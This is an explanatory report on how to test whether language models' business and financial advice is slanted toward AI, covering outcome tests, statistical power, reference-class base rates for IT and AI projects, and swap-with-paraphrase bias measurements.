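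In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 types of investor and found that the portfolios' historical performance matched that of professionally managed ones. If a model's training text described which shares had risen during those years, it could have chosen those shares without being able to predict which would rise in future.

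In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) avoided the problem by collecting models' stock recommendations every day and waiting for the results. The models mostly recommended companies getting a lot of media attention, and their picks didn't earn significantly more than similar shares.

Removing the invented company's name from its file would not prevent leakage. Even if the training text never mentioned the company, it probably included articles about how well the support systems of 2023 had worked. The model could then forecast accurately for old systems and still overrate new ones, so the test would miss the model's slant. As with the visa wages, a fair test needs outcomes from after the model's training ended that the model cannot search for online, which usually means waiting again.

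### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker proposed detecting discrimination from results. If a bank dislikes lending to a minority group, it will accept only the safest applicants from that group, so its loans to them should be more profitable than its other loans. The same test works in reverse for favoritism. A model biased toward AI will recommend AI projects that it would have rejected if they had involved another technology, so its AI recommendations should pay off less often than its other recommendations.

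The test is appealing because it doesn't require AI and non-AI projects to be equally good. If AI projects are better on average, a neutral adviser will recommend more of them, but the weakest AI project it recommends should be about as good as the weakest project it recommends of any other kind. The test is correct for projects that are only just good enough, which economists call marginal cases. But researchers usually have only the average for all approved projects, and comparing averages can give the wrong answer.

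Suppose every project costs $100,000 and returns either $200,000 or nothing, so it is worth buying if its chance of success is at least 50%. Two advisers each recommend 100 AI projects and 100 non-AI projects.

| Adviser | AI projects recommended | AI success rate | Other projects recommended | Other success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 with a 55% chance, 20 with a 90% chance | 62% | 20 with a 55% chance, 80 with a 90% chance | 83% |
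| Slanted toward AI | 20 with a 40% chance, 80 with a 90% chance | 80% | 80 with a 55% chance, 20 with a 90% chance | 62% |

The neutral adviser never recommends a project with less than a 50% chance of success. Its AI projects still succeed 21 points less often than its other projects, because many of the AI projects it sees are only slightly worth buying. Comparing averages would therefore make it look slanted toward AI. The slanted adviser recommends 20 AI projects that lose money on average, but its AI projects have a higher success rate than its other projects because most of the rest of its AI projects are excellent. Comparing only the weakest recommendations correctly distinguishes the two advisers. The neutral adviser's weakest AI and non-AI projects both have a 55% chance of success, while the slanted adviser's have chances of 40% and 55% respectively.

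A bank's marginal applicants are hard to identify because researchers can't see how close each decision was. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can take the invented company's file, reduce the number of support tickets a little at a time and repeat the question until the model stops recommending the system. Doing this for many AI and non-AI purchases would show which real companies were close to the model's cut-off, and the researcher could then compare how their purchases turned out.

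Even a perfect test of outcomes couldn't distinguish a preference for AI from a mistaken belief in its benefits, because both lead to the same recommendations that turn out badly.

### How many companies would it take?

Suppose the model gives a 75% chance to many companies like the invented one, and the true chance is 60%. If their results are independent, the number of companies we need to detect the error is about

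n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here *p₀* is the stated chance of success, 0.75, and *p₁* is the true chance if the forecast is wrong, 0.60. The 1.96 limits the risk of rejecting a correct forecast to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives us an 80% chance of detecting an error of this size. The formula gives a sample of 71 companies. We would expect about 53 of them to succeed if the model was right and about 43 if the true chance was 60%. We would reject the 75% forecast if 46 or fewer succeeded.

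Detecting a smaller error would take many more companies, about 610 if the true chance were 70%. To show slant rather than general optimism, we would also need results from non-AI purchases. If the model gave both kinds of purchase a 75% chance, and the true chances were 60% for AI and 75% for non-AI, we would need about 152 of each to detect the difference.

All these figures assume that one company's result has nothing to do with another's. But companies that buy AI support systems in the same year often use the same underlying models, and may have the same supplier. If the technology improves quickly, they all benefit, and if a recession cuts the number of customers, they all save less than they expected. When every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, *n* companies provide only as much information as this number of independent ones:

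effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Companies studied | Effective number if r = 0 | Effective number if r = 0.01 | Effective number if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 71 | 41.8 | 15.8 |
| 243 | 243 | 71.1 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 |
| Upper limit | None | 100 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any two companies. If each has a 60% chance of success, learning that one succeeded raises the other's chance to 62%, and learning that it failed lowers it to 57%. Yet with that correlation, no number of companies can provide more information than 20 independent ones, and we need 71. With 20 independent results, any success rate from about 56% to 94% would be compatible with a true chance of 75%. A critic who followed 10,000 companies through one AI boom and found that 60% succeeded therefore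 couldn't reject the model's 75% forecast.

Studying more companies averages out each company's own luck, but not luck they all share. To average that out, we would need results from several booms and slumps. Comparing AI purchases with other purchases made in the same years would remove the effect of a recession that hurt both equally. It wouldn't remove the effect of anything that affected AI alone, such as a sudden fall in the price of running the models.

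Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market* (Atefi, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan report that ten companies with substantial exposure to AI data centers make up about 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Somebody who owns several funds may therefore be making one large bet on AI. If AI shares rise for two years, thousands of investors who followed a model's enthusiastic advice will have done well, but their gains will mostly come from the same rise and so amount to little more than one piece of evidence about the advice.

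### Judging investments by expected loss

Finance has a way around some of this, which is to judge a portfolio by the return it should expect instead of the return it happened to get. Investors can reduce their risk by spreading their money across many companies, usually without giving up any expected return. An investor who holds only a few shares takes extra risk without being paid for it. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, measures the cost as "return loss", the expected return that an investor gives up by not diversifying, at the level of risk she has chosen. We can write it as

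return loss = S · σ − μ

Here *σ* is the portfolio's volatility, a measure of how much its returns swing, and *μ* is its expected return above that of a savings account. *S* is the expected extra return of a well-diversified portfolio for each unit of volatility.

Suppose a broad fund has an expected return 6 percentage points a year above that of savings and a volatility of 15%, so *S* is 0.4. An investor keeps half her money in savings and half in three technology shares. Her whole portfolio also has a volatility of 15%, but its expected return is only 3.5 points above that of savings. Her return loss is 0.4 × 15% − 3.5%, or 2.5 percentage points a year. If her three shares double next year, she will seem to have chosen well, but her return loss when she chose them will still have been 2.5 points.

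Baldinger used this measure to study an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, which an American wealth management platform introduced in November 2024. She compared how investors' behavior changed after they started using it with changes among investors at other stages of adoption. The share invested in index funds rather than individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. Return loss fell by an average of 0.43 points, worth $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 1.01 points for less diversified portfolios.

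People might start using an AI assistant just as they become interested in index funds, and the assistant would then get credit for a change already under way. Gupta describes a second test that makes that explanation less likely. In December 2025, the platform changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific products, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points, then fell by the same amount.

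This is strong evidence that the advice improved how these investors spread their risk, and nobody had to wait ten years for the returns. The result may not hold for questions asked in other ways, since the portfolios were undiversified when Carlin and colleagues asked models to recommend stocks. Advice from models can also be too cautious. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

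Return loss can reveal one form of slant toward AI, because an adviser who put all of a client's money into a few AI companies would score badly even during a boom. But if the benchmark is a broad index fund, return loss has the same weakness as market weights. An adviser who recommends the index during an AI bubble will have a return loss close to zero.

A critic could also use expected loss to judge the advice given to the invented company. Suppose the company would end up $80,000 ahead if the AI system succeeded and $150,000 behind if it failed. At the model's estimated 75% chance of success, the expected result is a gain of $22,500, so the company should buy. If the true chance is 60%, the expected result is a loss of $12,000, and the recommendation was a mistake even if the system happens to succeed. But someone has to estimate the true chance. Fund analysts can estimate risks from decades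 of daily prices, whereas the company would have to look at how similar projects ended.

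## What does the record of failed technology projects say about AI projects?

The record of past technology projects is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't provide a reliable success rate for AI purchases. The best-known figures, such as "95% of AI pilots fail", are based on different definitions of failure, and some don't come from any measurement. Advice to buy AI can still be sound when the failure rate is high, since a project that will probably fail can be worth trying if success would pay enough.

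### Forecasting from similar projects

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and felt they were doing well. Flyvbjerg (2006) describes what happened next in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Everyone wrote down an estimate of how long the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the course.

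The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, but he had been thinking about the plan. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, call this focus on the plan the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting the plan aside and looking at how similar projects ended. Those projects are the reference class, and their outcomes supply the base rate.

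The inside view tends to be too hopeful because a plan describes how things will go right. If a plan has ten independent steps, and each has a 95% chance of going as intended, the chance that all ten will is only about 60%. Flyvbjerg adds that people competing for money exaggerate benefits and understate costs to get their projects approved. The invented company's model could be too optimistic for both reasons if it relies on the supplier's estimate of the savings.

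Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for useful statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how those projects ended, including how widely their results varied.
3. Start from the typical result, and move away from it only as far as the evidence about the new project justifies.

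Even a brief reminder of the outside view can reduce optimism. Flyvbjerg describes a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings that were 20% lower. Railway forecasts have also been too optimistic. The railways in Flyvbjerg's data cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. In 2004, the British government decided to use reference class forecasting, which applies the outside view, for large transport projects.

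Planners often resist the method because they think their project is unlike any other. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was on a ten-point scale. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. But the managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so those who had gone over budget had a motive to rate their projects as more unique.

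### What IT projects have cost

Most IT projects cost roughly what their planners expected, but a few cost far more. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects and found an average overrun of 27%. One in six went over budget by 200% on average. The clothing company Levi Strauss, for example, planned to spend less than $5 million on a new system and ended up with a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. The projects in this sample cost $167 million on average, and 92% belonged to public agencies, so they have little in common with a $200,000 purchase by a company with 60 employees.

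*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a later sample that includes many smaller projects. It compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The worst overrun was on a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The paper reported that 26.5% of projects more than doubled their budgets, but the *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this was a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Of all 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) more than doubled their budgets.

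The researchers found that these large overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under the familiar bell curve. With their estimates, the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its budget is about

P(more than x times) = 10.6% × (x/2)^(−1.3), for x above 2

This gives a 4.3% chance of costing more than four times the budget and a 1.3% chance of costing more than ten times. The formula underestimates overruns beyond ten times, so the real record was somewhat worse. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared IT with 22 other kinds of project and found that IT had the most dangerous cost risk. According to a summary by Percival, 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, and those went over by an average of 453%. The paper estimates a tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite,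 so adding more projects could raise the 453% a lot.

These figures probably make IT projects look better than they are. In the 2022 study, only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted took part, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects well. The researchers also left out cancelled projects because organizations rarely record the final cost of those projects.

The invented company also needs to know how much a system is likely to benefit it. A system can go over budget and still save a lot of money, or cost what the company expected and save nothing. Records of benefits are much scarcer than records of costs. Only 38 of the 219 projects in the uniqueness study had figures that the researchers could use to compare planned and actual benefits.

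### The Standish figures

The most famous failure rate for software comes from the Standish Group, a research firm. In 1994, it reported that only 16% of projects succeeded. It defined success by how accurately a project's managers had predicted the cost, the time and the features. Eveleens and Verhoef, in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object that this test doesn't measure success and that it penalizes errors in only one direction. A project with a budget of $100,000 fails if it costs $101,000 but passes if it costs $40,000, although the estimate is far less accurate in the second case. The definition also encourages bad forecasting, because managers can improve their success rate by doubling all their estimates. Eveleens and Verhoef therefore consider the figures meaningless.

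The same 1994 report put the average cost overrun at 189%, seven times the 27% average that Flyvbjerg and Budzier later found. Researchers and government advisers cited the 189% figure so often that Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006) examined it in *How large are software cost overruns?* Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, studied 1,355 public IT projects and found that the typical one stayed within its budget but took 24% longer than planned. Under Standish's test, such a project would not count as a full success because it was late, even if it was very useful.

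### Where the AI failure rates come from

The widespread claim that 85% of AI projects fail seems to have started as a prediction. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces it to a 2018 press release from the research firm Gartner, which forecast that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Gartner hadn't counted any failures, and a system that makes some biased errors can still be worth having.

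In 2024, the research organization RAND published a report on why AI projects fail. Many articles have since credited it with finding that more than 80% do, but RAND was citing other people's research for that figure, as ITPro makes clear. RAND itself interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about the causes of failure. Such interviews can reveal common mistakes, but they can't show how often projects fail, particularly if the researchers ask mainly about projects that went wrong. The figure has since become more precise but no better supported. MyBusinessFuture's *80% AI Failure Rate* (2026) attributes a rate of 80.3% to RAND, then reports a Gartner finding that one in five AI projects in IT infrastructure fails completely.

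The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land. This isn't a random sample of AI purchases. The meaning of the 95% also changes between passages. The report's summary says 95% of organizations got no return. Another passage, which appears in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), says 5% of integrated pilots were extracting millions in value and most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025), in *Fortune*, described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth.

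If success meant millions of dollars, the invented company could not be in that 5%, even though its support system would pay for itself by saving a little over $200,000, a good result for a small company. "No measurable effect" can also include real gains that nobody measured, such as time employees saved and spent on other work.

Surveys from 2026 are more relevant to current AI, but they measure still other things. Gartner (2026) surveyed managers of IT infrastructure, who often reported failures when they expected AI to repair systems or manage complicated work on its own. *AI Rollback* (2026) describes a survey by the AI vendor CambrianEdge.ai, and *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports on firms that gave up projects because their goals were unclear. Other surveys measure how far AI has spread within an organization. *International report shows only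 a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* (Kitson, 2026) describes one by Gartner, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents McKinsey's annual survey. *Only 21% of Enterprise AI Initiatives Scale to Production* (Blake, 2026) reports two more, from the research firm IDC and from Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service.

| Survey | Who or what it counted | Outcome | Share |
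|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April | AI projects in IT infrastructure | Failed completely | 20% |
| Gartner, April | Managers of IT infrastructure | Had at least one failure | 57% |
| CambrianEdge.ai, June | Organizations | Abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |
| Hale's report, November | Firms | Had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals | Over 50% |
| Parloa, January | AI initiatives at large companies | Reached full use with measurable returns | 21% |
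| IDC, August | 1,900 organizations | Reached the "optimized" stage of AI maturity | 3.1% |
| Gartner, September | Organizations of 1,303 respondents | Spread AI across several business units or put AI first | 22% |
| McKinsey, August | Organizations with revenue above $1 billion | Were scaling up AI agents | 40% |

Most of these results show how far organizations had got when they answered. A project that started the month before hasn't had time to spread through a company, but that doesn't make it a failure. The invented company may never spread AI across several business units, because it has only one support team and wants to buy one system. Some publishers also have an interest in the results. A vendor can use a high failure rate to advertise its product as the remedy, or a high success rate to advertise AI.

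### Why the rates can't be averaged

Gartner's April survey shows that the failure rate depends on whether researchers count projects or managers. If each project has a 20% chance of failing, a manager with four independent projects has a 59% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁴). So "one in five projects failed" and "57% of managers had a failure" can describe the same situation. For the same reason, large companies with many pilots are more likely to have abandoned at least one, even if they choose their projects well.

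Different definitions of failure can produce an even wider range. Suppose 20 companies each start five AI projects. They abandon 20 of the 100 projects and keep the other 80, of which 45 don't recover their costs and 35 do. Five of those 35 earn millions. The failure rate is 20% if failure means being abandoned, 65% if it also includes not recovering costs, and 95% if it means not earning millions. The abandoned projects belong to 14 of the companies, so 70% of companies have abandoned at least one.

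| What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a project | 20% of projects |
| Not recovering the cost | 65% of projects |
| Having abandoned at least one project | 70% of companies |
| Not earning millions | 95% of projects |

All four rates are correct. Their average, 62.5%, doesn't measure anything, and it is close to 65% only by coincidence. If each company had run more projects, the third rate would probably have been higher even if the projects were no worse. Only the second rate fits the invented company's question, and even that rate needs a two-year deadline to match the model's forecast.

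The published surveys can't be combined to recover that rate, and, as the previous section explained, studies of productivity and profit don't provide it either. We would need to know how many projects each firm ran, when they began, and what they cost and saved. A researcher could collect this from a few hundred companies and learn more than from all the headline figures together.

### Which projects are similar enough?

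Every project belongs to many reference classes, and each can have a different base rate. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. An AI support system is business software, so it could be compared with decades of IT projects. It is also an early use of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can adopt, like electricity or the computer. Or it may be so different from both that only recent AI purchases are relevant.

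Each possible baseline has drawbacks. Old IT projects are plentiful, but most involved software that followed fixed rules, whereas a language model can misunderstand a customer or invent a refund policy. We can learn from the history of electricity and computers how slowly benefits may arrive, but not how often individual purchases succeed. Recent AI purchases are the closest match, but few have run for two years, and those that have began with older models.

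In this invented example, the choice changes the verdict on the model's 75% forecast:

| Reference class | Projects that paid off | Base rate | 95% confidence interval | The model's 75% looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business software | 3,000 of 5,000 | 60% | 59% to 61% | 15 points too high |
| AI projects at all kinds of company | 350 of 1,000 | 35% | 32% to 38% | 40 points too high |
| This year's AI support systems at small companies | 5 of 6 | 83% | 36% to 99.6% | 8 points too low |

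An enthusiast would tend to choose the last class and a sceptic the second. The last class is the most similar to the company's purchase, but its six cases are too few to rule out a success rate of 40%. The interval for all business software is narrow, but a confidence interval only covers chance variation within a class, so its narrowness doesn't show that all business software is the right class to use.

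How quickly a class of past projects goes out of date depends on why they failed. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, and METR's results for programmers have shifted from a slowdown toward a speed-up. McKinsey's survey found that the share of large organizations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%, which suggests that better technology isn't enough. Of the managers in Gartner's April survey who had suffered setbacks, 38% said a lack of skills was still holding AI back, and 38% of managers blamed poor or scarce data for failures. A more capable model may cope better with messy data, but the company still has to decide what it wants from the model.

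Suppose a purchase pays off only if the technology works well and the company manages to use it, and the two are independent. If the chances were once 50% and 70%, the base rate was 35%. If better models have raised the first chance to 90%, the base rate is now 63%. Even perfect technology would raise it only to 70%, still below the model's 75%. Old cases can therefore still be useful for judging how companies handle new software, even when they are no longer useful for judging what AI can do.

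There is also some reason to doubt claims that the past no longer applies. In the 2022 study of IT projects, the size of cost overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years it covered, although the technology changed a lot. But this is evidence about budgets for ordinary IT, and today's AI is improving much faster at doing the work itself.

### Is a poor reference class better than none?

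Flyvbjerg admits that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. But without one, the forecaster has to rely on the plan, and such forecasts have a poor record. The curriculum team's reference class was only a handful of projects that one man remembered, but it gave a much better forecast than any of the team's own estimates.

An imperfect reference class can also set a limit. Flyvbjerg (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, recalls that Swedish officials wanted to know how much it might cost to dismantle nuclear power plants, but he thought no comparable record existed. One official suggested using his data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a "floor", assuming nuclear work would be riskier. The government could then collect payments from the industry and adjust them as it learned more.

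That solution is harder to copy for AI because people disagree about which way to adjust. A sceptic would adjust down from the success rate of ordinary software because AI is less predictable, while an enthusiast would adjust up because AI can do work that ordinary software can't. They could still agree to start from 60% and ask each other to justify their adjustments. The choice of reference class can also be slanted, but a critic can see which class an adviser chose and try another. An unexplained estimate of 75% is much harder to inspect. Forecasters can reduce the temptation to choose a convenient class by writing down their choice before they look up its base rate.

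The case for base rates doesn't show that a language model forecasts as badly as a human planner. A model's training data may include accounts of thousands of projects, and its forecast may reflect them without mentioning them. But the data may just as easily contain mostly success stories. Stating the base rate in the prompt can remove a model's optimism, as discussed in a later section.

### The company's 75%

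Suppose that 35% is the right base rate for the invented company. The model could still be right to give this company a 75% chance, if it had good evidence that the company was unusually likely to succeed. Bayes' rule tells us how good the evidence must be:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The likelihood ratio is how likely the evidence would be at a company whose purchase will pay off, divided by how likely it would be at one whose purchase won't. A 35% chance gives odds of 35/65, or about 0.54, and a 75% chance gives odds of 3. Evidence that raises the chance from 35% to 75% must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3/0.54, or about 5.6.

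A careful trial might provide that much evidence. If 84% of systems that will pay off pass a test on a month of the company's real questions, and only 15% of the others do, the ratio is 5.6. A good sales demonstration is much weaker evidence. If 95% of eventual successes and 90% of eventual failures began with one, seeing it should raise the chance of success only from 35% to about 36%. An enthusiastic manager probably adds little too, since most companies that buy a system have one.

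Several weaker facts can together raise the chance of success just as much. If the company's customers mostly ask simple questions, and that is twice as common among successes as among failures, the chance rises to 52%. Another fact with a ratio of 2.8 would then bring it to 75%. But multiplying the ratios like this works only when the facts are independent among the successes and among the failures. "Customers ask simple questions" and "the help pages already answer most questions" may describe the same advantage, in which case counting both in full would make the forecast too optimistic.

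If the model knew only that the company had 60 employees and $200,000 to spend, it had no such evidence, and its forecast had an expected signed error of +40 points. With the 60% base rate for business software, it would have needed a ratio of only 2, so the choice of reference class affects how much the company must prove. To show that the model is slanted toward AI rather than optimistic in general, a critic would also have to find that its forecasts exceed the base rate by more for AI projects than for other projects, even though the evidence for the AI projects is no better.

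### When a likely failure is worth buying

Suppose the system would bring in $600,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a 35% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.35 × $600,000, or $210,000, which is $10,000 more than the system costs. The model would then be right to recommend buying, assuming the company can bear the risk, even though its 75% estimate was much too high and the purchase will probably fail.

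The purchase breaks even, on average, when the chance of success equals the cost divided by the benefit. Here that is $200,000/$600,000, or 33%. If success would bring in only the $216,000 from the earlier example, the company would need a 93% chance. At the model's optimistic 75%, it would lose an average of $38,000, so the forecast would contradict the recommendation to buy. A critic who cites a 65% failure rate against the purchase, or an enthusiast who cites a 75% success rate for it, leaves out the cost and the benefit.

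A low chance of success is easier to accept for a company that can make many such bets. If a large company made 100 independent purchases like this one, it would come out ahead about 62% of the time, compared with 35% for a single purchase. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that managers are often too cautious because they judge each risk separately. They also think that managers forecast too optimistically, and the two mistakes can partly cancel out. But a company with 60 employees may have good reason to be cautious if losing $200,000 would force layoffs.

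Cost overruns could turn the project's expected gain of $10,000 into a loss. The median private project in the 2022 study cost slightly less than its estimate, but the average one cost 1.4 times its estimate, and expected value depends on the average. If the company's $200,000 is an estimate with the same risk of overruns, the expected cost is $280,000, and a 35% chance of $600,000 leaves an expected loss of $70,000. Raising the chance of success to 40% would still leave an expected loss of $40,000. A contract that fixed the price at $200,000 would restore the $10,000 gain, even with a 35% chance of success.

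## What does swapping AI for another technology in the same question show?

Swapping AI for another technology in the same question shows whether a model's advice changes with the technology named, but not whether it should change, since some technologies suit a given task better than others. Giving a job an AI-related title raised models' salary estimates by about 10%, but no published study appears to have tested advice about adopting AI by swapping in other technologies.

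### Why a swap looks neutral

Critics can't use a base rate until they agree on which past projects resemble this one. A swap prompt seems to avoid the need for that agreement. A researcher asks the invented company's question twice, once about an AI customer-support system and once about a conventional one, and keeps the 60 employees, the $200,000 and the two years the same. If the model gives the AI system a 75% chance of paying for itself and the conventional system 65%, the researcher has found a 10-point gap without assuming anything about whether AI pays for itself. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test in a few minutes.

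Swaps are most convincing when the options differ only in name. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One was a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the researchers had made up the other nine. A fair model would recommend each product about 10% of the time, but the paper concludes that the models picked the name they recognized. Even a brand name may provide some evidence of quality, though weak, since a well-known company has more to lose from a bad product. The labels "AI" and "conventional" are much stronger evidence because they describe how the system works.

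### How much an AI job title adds

Trabelsi and colleagues followed up their salary test with a swap. They took the 495 matched blocks that contained exactly one AI job and one non-AI job, and asked each of the 11 models to estimate each job's salary twice, once under each of the two titles. The occupation, place, industry, year and number of positions stayed the same. For each job, they divided the estimate under the AI title by the estimate under the other title, then averaged the logarithms of these ratios, as in their course test.

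The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.99% to 11.35%. Some increase would be correct if AI jobs really pay more. In the official records for the same pairs, wages were 2.66% higher for the AI jobs, so the models added more than the records support:

1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073, an excess of 7.32%

A model that estimated $100,000 under the ordinary title would typically estimate $110,170 under the AI title, though the records would justify only $102,660.

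The 10.17% is more reliable than the 7.32% because it describes only the models' behavior, so errors in the wage records can't affect it. The 7.32% also depends on the recorded wages, which may leave out extra pay for AI skills. If the true premium for these jobs were 10%, the models would have estimated it almost exactly.

The researchers also changed whole job titles, because the records contained too few jobs whose titles differed only by the word "AI". A swap might replace "Programmer Analyst" with "Machine Learning Scientist", and the word "Scientist" alone could raise the estimate. A follow-up could compare "Software Engineer" with "AI Software Engineer", and also with "Security Software Engineer" to see whether any specialty has the same effect.

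### How far answers move for no good reason

Models often change their answers when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that every swap changes the wording as well as what the researcher is testing. They therefore add a paraphrase control, in which a second model rewords the original question, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of its tokens (words and parts of words) as the swap does. The swap counts as having an effect only if it changes the answers more than the rewording does.

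The edits being compared need to change similar amounts of text because bigger rewordings have bigger effects. In one test, a model judged whether patients could look after themselves at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. A researcher who compared a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would probably miss a real effect of the swap.

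The control can change the conclusion. Yang and colleagues gave two models 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. The smaller model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% is little evidence that the model responded to gender. The larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, so the larger model did seem to respond to gender, though only slightly.

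They also re-examined a study reporting that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests showed an effect larger than a paraphrase would produce. All five involved the smaller model and patients who wrote in colorful language, with exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender.

The other 115 results don't prove that gender and style have no effect. Real effects are harder to detect with only 100 cases and with paraphrases that may accidentally change the meaning. The method can still detect some effects, since the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male.

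### Keeping the direction

The share of answers that change is a poor measure of slant because it ignores which way they change. Suppose a researcher rewords the AI question for four companies, then separately changes "conventional" to "AI" in a second question. These are the invented changes in the model's estimate, in percentage points:

| Change to the question | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Average size | Average with sign |
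|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | +12 | −9 | +8 | −11 | 10 | 0 |
| Conventional to AI | +9 | +12 | +8 | +11 | 10 | +10 |

Rewording the question and swapping the technology both change the estimates by 10 points on average, so a test based only on the size of the change would show no difference between them. But rewording raises some estimates and lowers others, while swapping the technology always raises them.

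When researchers suspect a lean in one particular direction, Yang and colleagues recommend a signed regression:

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

Here *Δᵢ* is the answer to question *i* after the swap minus the answer to its paraphrase, and *εᵢ* is noise. For the company, *dᵢ* would be +1 when the swap puts AI into a question and −1 when it takes AI out. The coefficient *β* is the average of *dᵢΔᵢ*. If adding AI raises estimates by 10 points and removing it lowers them by 10, *β* is 10.

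With this method they found a real gender effect in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the answer "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 38%. But the models were already nearly certain about most biographies, so changing the gender altered only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than paraphrasing did. Someone who counted changed answers might have dismissed the bias as negligible.

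The gap between 65% and 75% is about the same size, 0.48 in log-odds. But Yang and colleagues also reanalyzed a set of 70 decisions about people, in which changing a person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds by up to 1. None of those effects stood out from the effects of paraphrasing. So a 10-point gap from one pair of questions is weak evidence that the model's estimates depend on the technology. We could conclude that they do if the gap averaged 10 points over many companies and wordings, and paraphrasing did not consistently shift the estimates in one direction.

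Trabelsi and colleagues had no paraphrase control for their title swap. But they averaged signed changes over 990 jobs, so random sensitivity to wording should mostly have cancelled out. A paraphrase control also couldn't have shown whether "Machine Learning" or "Scientist" caused the increase.

### When equal treatment is wrong

Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to something, not whether it should be. Gender shouldn't matter in their medical questions, but the technology inside a support system should, because it affects how many questions the system can answer, how often it gets them wrong and what it costs to run. An adviser who gave every technology the same chance would ignore useful information.

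The closest published test to a swap in advice about adopting AI is about recruitment.

 

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at identifying the best candidates, then swapped the two terms and asked again. They scored each answer from −2 to +2 and reversed the sign for the second claim, so a model that treated both claims alike would average zero. Across 12 languages, all ten models favored AI-assisted hiring, with averages from +0.29 to +1.04. Most models rejected the claim for human-only hiring more firmly than they endorsed the claim for AI-assisted hiring.

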